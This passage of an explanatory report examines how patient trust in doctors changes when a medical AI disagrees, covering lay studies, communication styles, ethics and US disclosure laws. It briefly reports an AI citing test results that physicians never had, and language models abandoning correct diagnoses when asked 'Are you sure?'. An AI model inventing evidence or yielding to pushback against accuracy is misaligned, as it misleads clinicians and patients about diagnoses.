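Laypeople followed the AI too little when it was right and too much when it was wrong. The AI was right 83% of the time, so participants would have scored higher than their 75.8% by copying every answer. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, which may be why a good explanation didn't help them spot a good answer.

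The 153 primary care doctors in the same research had to name the skin disease without a list to choose from, which was harder, and wrong explanations did them much less harm. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, even doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Patients who have already heard their doctor's reasoning may also be harder to mislead than these laypeople, who used the AI on their own, but the researchers didn't test that.

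People who can't tell whether advice is accurate may judge it by whether it sounds right. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT gave advice about diet and chest pain. All of the advice was accurate, but for half of the participants it went against common expectations. For example, a person with chest discomfort was told that a heart attack was unlikely and that they should treat acid reflux, instead of being told to go to the emergency room.

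People rated the surprising advice less credible than the expected advice (3.12 versus 3.46 out of 5). The gap was 0.48 points for chest pain and 0.20 for diet. They also rated the human nurse (3.53) more credible than the AI nurse (3.13) or ChatGPT (3.21), but surprising advice lowered credibility by about the same amount for all three.

This could distort how patients weigh a disagreement. When an AI urges another test and the doctor considers it unnecessary, the AI's advice is what most people expect to hear, particularly if they are frightened. The doctor may be correct and still sound less believable, which would help explain the undercall penalty. Landrum and colleagues didn't show people two conflicting opinions, so this remains to be tested.

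Patients are much better placed to check facts about themselves. They can tell whether the AI is missing something they just told the doctor, or is basing its objection on something that never happened. In one of the cases from Pakistan that Bihorac describes, a woman had drooping eyelids and trouble swallowing, and her blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited electrical muscle test results that the physicians had never been given. A real patient would have known whether she had taken that test.

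## How can a doctor tell a patient that the AI disagrees?

When an AI disagrees with a doctor, the doctor can play the disagreement down or discuss it openly. The Penn State researchers have recommended both.

In Penn State's release, Cheng Chen says a doctor can communicate the disagreement "in implicit ways", such as by mentioning that one of their tools has picked out a few points worth a closer look and offering to explore them with the patient. S. Shyam Sundar instead recommends that the doctor point out the disagreement and show that they are handling it, which he expects to make them seem less lazy. He also thinks patients will be less uncertain if the doctor explains why the AI might have disagreed. His example is that results from an AI trained on data about mostly white, Western people might not apply to a patient who isn't Western.

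Chen's wording doesn't tell the patient that the tool is an AI or that it disagreed, while Sundar's approach tells the patient both. Which works better depends on why AI disagreement lowers trust in the doctor. If patients become unsure because they hear two advisers disagree, soft wording could prevent that. Leaving out the word "AI" might help most with patients who believe machines are accurate, because it wouldn't remind them of that belief. But if patients mind a doctor who seems idle or overruled, they need to see the doctor address the AI's objection.

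### One disagreement in both styles

In the following invented exchange, a patient has come about stress, poor sleep and a racing heart, and the doctor recommends CBT. The AI disagrees and recommends a blood test first, because an overactive thyroid can cause the same symptoms. The doctor knows that the patient's thyroid test was normal two months ago, but nobody gave the AI that result.

In the indirect style, the doctor says, "One of the tools I use has picked out your racing heart as something to look at more closely. Shall we go through it together?" The patient asks, "Does it think something's wrong?" The doctor replies, "It's just being thorough. Your blood test two months ago was fine."

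In the direct style, the doctor says, "I asked an AI program to check my advice, and it disagrees with me. It recommends testing your thyroid before you start therapy." The patient again asks whether something is wrong. The doctor replies, "I don't think so. It didn't have your blood test from two months ago, which was normal, so I still recommend CBT. If your heart is still racing in three weeks, we'll repeat the test."

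The indirect doctor's first remark is vague but true. However, "It's just being thorough" avoids the patient's question. An honest answer would have been "Yes, it would test your thyroid first", and from then on the two conversations would have been much the same. Chen's wording may therefore work best as a gentle way to begin, as long as the doctor answers plainly when the patient asks what the tool found.

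### Did the researchers test their advice?

Chen and colleagues don't seem to have tested this advice. In the abstracts of their journal article and conference paper, they describe varying only whether the AI agreed or disagreed, and the release presents the advice as suggestions. To test it, they would have needed several groups in which CareBot disagreed and Dr. Alex responded differently in each.

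The journal abstract also mentions suggestions for communicating AI *agreement*, which the release leaves out. Doctors may need those just as much, since, according to the abstract, it was agreement that made Dr. Alex seem lazier. Doctors could point out that they reached their own view before consulting the AI, which seemed to reassure people in the German eye experiments.

No experiment seems to have compared the indirect and direct styles. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay and colleagues, who ran the lung scan experiment, called for tests of how to communicate disagreements. Their participants saw both the AI's reading of the scan and its separate recommendation, and the researchers note that people might react differently to the reading alone. Showing only the reading would be close to Chen's wording, in which the tool raises points but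 recommends nothing. More than a year later, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* still listed disagreement between clinicians and AI as a subject for future studies.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple, with three groups in which CareBot disagrees with Dr. Alex. Dr. Alex would respond indirectly in the first group, respond directly with a reason in the second, and just repeat the advice in the third. With 175 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups. They could then tell the indirect group that the AI had disagreed and measure trust again, to see how finding out later affects it.

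### What happens when doctors admit they are unsure?

The closest evidence comes from research on doctors who admit their own doubts. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 111 members of the UK public two videos of a consultation about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis several times in one video and never in the other.

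About 64% of people preferred the more open doctor, even though that doctor worried them more, by 1.14 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Trust hardly changed. The estimated rise was 0.17 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.30 to a rise of 0.65.

This doesn't fit well with Chen and colleagues' explanation for the effect of CareBot's disagreement, which is that uncertainty itself lowers trust. Patients may mind uncertainty less when the doctor raises it, because it then looks like honesty rather than a mistake that someone else caught. If so, Sundar's advice is the better of the two. But Cox and colleagues measured worry rather than perceived medical uncertainty, and nobody in their videos contradicted the doctor. Their participants were also older and better educated than the general public.

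But Cox and colleagues cite a pediatric study in which doctors who openly expressed uncertainty seemed less competent and inspired less trust. The review *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* found mixed effects on patients' experience of care. Patients responded better when the doctor also listened to their concerns and asked about their feelings, and trust tended to be higher when the doctor had a plan for dealing with the uncertainty. In the invented exchange, the promise to repeat the blood test is such a plan.

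The same review reports that patients didn't mind a doctor consulting other clinicians, books or the internet, and sometimes gained confidence in the doctor. But they lost confidence in a doctor who asked a nurse for help. Patients seem to take a doctor's choice of adviser as a sign of how much the doctor knows, and it isn't clear whether they would see an AI as more like a reference book or more like the nurse.

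Doctors disagree about how openly to discuss uncertainty. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, one doctor thought that openness builds trust because it "shows that you're making the effort to explain", which is almost the opposite of perceived laziness. Others feared that patients would doubt their competence, and one saw no point in telling a patient that a clear CT scan might have missed something.

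### What do patients want to know?

Most patients say they want the doctor to explain a disagreement. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 226 people at a medical center in Alabama who were about to have a CT or MRI scan. Of the 222 who answered a question about disagreements, 201 wanted the doctor's report to explain why the doctor disagreed with the AI, and 19 preferred a summary that left out the AI's result.

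McGhee and colleagues also asked people how a doctor who disagrees with the AI should proceed with their care. Of the 219 who answered, 88 chose an option in which the doctor considers the AI's result without directly telling them about it, 21 wanted the doctor to hide the result, and 110 chose "Other". Neither of the specific options involved telling the patient, so many of the 110 may have wanted that, but we can't tell from the survey.

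People can also want information that makes them trust their doctor less. In the Milan mammogram study, a conflicting AI result without an explanation had that effect. The Alabama patients asked for the explanation as well as the result, which fits Sundar's advice better than Chen's but doesn't show how much trust an explanation would preserve. Two-thirds of them said they knew little or nothing about AI in medicine, so they may not have imagined how a disagreement would feel.

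### Can the doctor explain why the AI disagreed?

A doctor often won't know why an AI disagreed. An AI trained mostly on data from white, Western patients may well be less accurate for other people, but that doesn't show it was wrong about a particular patient.

Even a less accurate AI can give the patient reason to doubt the doctor. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the AI was no more accurate than the doctor, but its disagreement still lowered the doctor's chance of being right from 80% to 50%.

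A doctor could also use the same explanation to dismiss any AI opinion about a patient from an underrepresented group, and that patient might reasonably wonder why the doctor consulted the AI.

Specific reasons are more useful. In the invented exchange, the AI lacked a blood test result that bears directly on its objection, and the patient can confirm having had the test. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, recommend that doctors look for reasons of this kind and treat disagreement as a "diagnostic signal". They say the doctor should check what information the AI had and lacked, and what its makers designed it to do. If the stakes are high enough, the doctor should then try another method or get a second opinion. They based this framework on 21 published sources and haven't yet tested it in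 clinics.

Asking the AI to reconsider is a poor way to find out whether it or the doctor is right. Di Palma and colleagues describe an evaluation of ten language models, in which the models' diagnoses became less accurate overall after someone asked, "Are you sure?", because the models changed more correct answers to incorrect ones than the reverse. If an AI backs down when a doctor asks this in front of a patient, the doctor and patient have learned little about who was right.

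### Does indirect wording hide too much?

The main ethical objection to Chen's wording is that it protects trust in the doctor by withholding something the patient would want to know. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that clinicians must disclose their use of AI for treatment recommendations, because not doing so is likely to interfere with patients' choices and with shared decision-making. That argument concerns the use of AI, but the case for disclosing a disagreement may be stronger, because a disagreement can change the patient's decision. In the biopsy experiment by Detjen and colleagues, the AI's recommendation led many people to choose a biopsy that the physician thought unnecessary. If the information changes so many decisions, doctors can't easily argue that patients don't need it.

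However, some of those people may have changed their minds because they gave the AI too much weight. As in the earlier cancer screening example, the doctor may still be very likely to be right, but a patient who hears only that "the AI found something" will probably imagine much worse odds. Columbia DBMI points out that when a patient already believes an AI's wrong answer, the doctor has to diagnose the problem and also talk the patient out of that answer.

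This is a good reason to put an AI's opinion in context, but it doesn't justify hiding it. A doctor who knows how often the AI raises false alarms can share that rate with the patient. Learning the AI's error rate made mock jurors more lenient toward radiologists, and it might reassure patients too.

Doctors have made similar arguments for silence before. Cox and colleagues recall that doctors once thought it acceptable to withhold a diagnosis of terminal cancer to avoid distressing the patient. Doctors also commonly withheld information because they thought patients wouldn't understand it or that explaining it would take too long. Research in palliative care has since repeatedly found that patients value honesty about their prognosis, even when it is poor. The comparison has limits, because a terminal illness is a fact about the patient, while an AI's objection may be a mistake. Doctors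 also don't tell patients about every idea they consider and reject.

So doctors need some way to decide which disagreements to mention. Di Palma and colleagues consider an AI's influence "material" when its output is a reason for choosing, excluding or prioritizing an option, or for deciding how urgent the care is. This test could miss cases where a doctor considers an AI's objection and rejects it. The recommendation stays the same, so the doctor might conclude that the AI had no influence and there is nothing to disclose.

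Doctors would do better to ask whether the patient might reasonably choose differently if they knew about the AI's objection. A doctor could then leave out an AI's recommendation for a slightly different lab test but would have to mention that it had flagged possible cancer. This would also keep the number of discussions manageable.

Sometimes the AI and the doctor recommend different treatments that are both reasonable. Madanay and colleagues note that offering only the doctor's recommendation may then be paternalistic, while offering both can burden the patient with a choice between the doctor's expertise and the AI's. The doctor can make this easier by comparing the treatments rather than the advisers. For example, the doctor could say that CBT and regular exercise can both help with stress, and that the AI favored exercise, but then suggest starting with CBT because the patient's main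 problem is worrying at night.

Indirect wording is also risky for the doctor because the patient may later discover the disagreement. Many patients can read their medical records online, and a record might include the AI's assessment. A patient who was told there were "a few points to explore" and then reads that the AI rated the treatment unsuitable may feel misled and trust the doctor less than if the doctor had told them from the start.

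### What do California, Texas and Illinois require?

None of the main AI disclosure and therapy laws in these three states specifically requires a doctor to tell a patient that an AI disagreed.

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law took effect on January 1, 2025. According to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), it exempts messages that a licensed health care provider has read and reviewed. A clinic would therefore have to include the notice if CareBot sent its verdict straight to a patient, but probably not if the doctor reviewed the verdict first. Whether the AI agreed with the doctor doesn't affect the requirement.

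The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't specifically require physicians to tell patients that they use AI. It adds that only a licensed human may practice medicine and that an AI may not represent itself as a physician. A California clinic therefore couldn't present Dr. Alex to patients as a doctor. The board was analyzing AB 1979, a bill still pending in May 2026. The version it examined would have prohibited clinical decisions based solely on an AI's output and required independent professional judgment. The board's summary doesn't mention a duty to tell patients what the AI concluded.

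Texas comes closest to requiring disclosure in a case like CareBot's. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 1, 2025, requires health care practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's medical record. Civil penalties can reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. The law doesn't mention disclosing the AI's conclusions, and the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the law doesn't specify how physicians should disclose their use of AI.

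A second Texas law, House Bill 149, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a health care service or treatment, generally by the date they provide it. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page. A doctor could therefore comply with both laws without saying that the AI disagreed. Disclosing only the use of AI may be the worst option for trust, since people tend to think less of a doctor when that is all they know. Di Palma and colleagues interpret Italian law as supporting a meaningful explanation during the consent process rather than a general notice about technology.

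The Illinois *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law on August 1, 2025, is meant to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy. According to OPEN MINDS, which covers the behavioral health industry, the act prohibits using AI to conduct therapy, create treatment plans or make diagnoses, but allows administrative uses such as taking notes. A company that offered sessions with the chatbot Dr. Alex to the Illinois public as therapy would very probably break the law. The law firm HeplerBroom says the act also covers providers in other states who serve Illinois residents.

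It is less clear whether a human therapist in Illinois could consult CareBot. CareBot judges a treatment plan that the therapist has already made, but an AI that rejects CBT comes close to recommending treatment itself. HeplerBroom advises therapists who use AI for supplementary tasks to obtain written consent that explains how and why they use it. Patients would sign such a form before the AI gave its opinion, so it couldn't tell them what the AI had concluded. (The act's limits on using AI are aimed mainly at therapists such as psychologists and social workers, and may not apply to physicians in the same way.)

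| Law | What it requires | Specific duty to reveal a disagreement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, AB 3030 | A notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them | No |
| Texas, SB 1188 | Disclosure that a practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations | No |
| Texas, HB 149 | A plain-language disclosure that a provider uses AI in a health care service or treatment | No |
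| Illinois, therapy act | Human professionals to conduct therapy, and written consent for some supporting uses of AI | No |

Doctors may still have to disclose the substance of an AI's objection under more general rules. Cox and colleagues describe two in the UK. The *Montgomery* case concerned a doctor's duty to tell patients about a treatment's material risks and any reasonable alternatives, and the General Medical Council tells doctors in its guidance to explain when they are uncertain about a diagnosis. So if an AI alerts a UK doctor to a reasonable alternative, the doctor should tell the patient about it, but doesn't necessarily have to say that the idea came from an AI. If the AI's objection leaves the doctor unsure of the diagnosis, the doctor should tell the patient that too.
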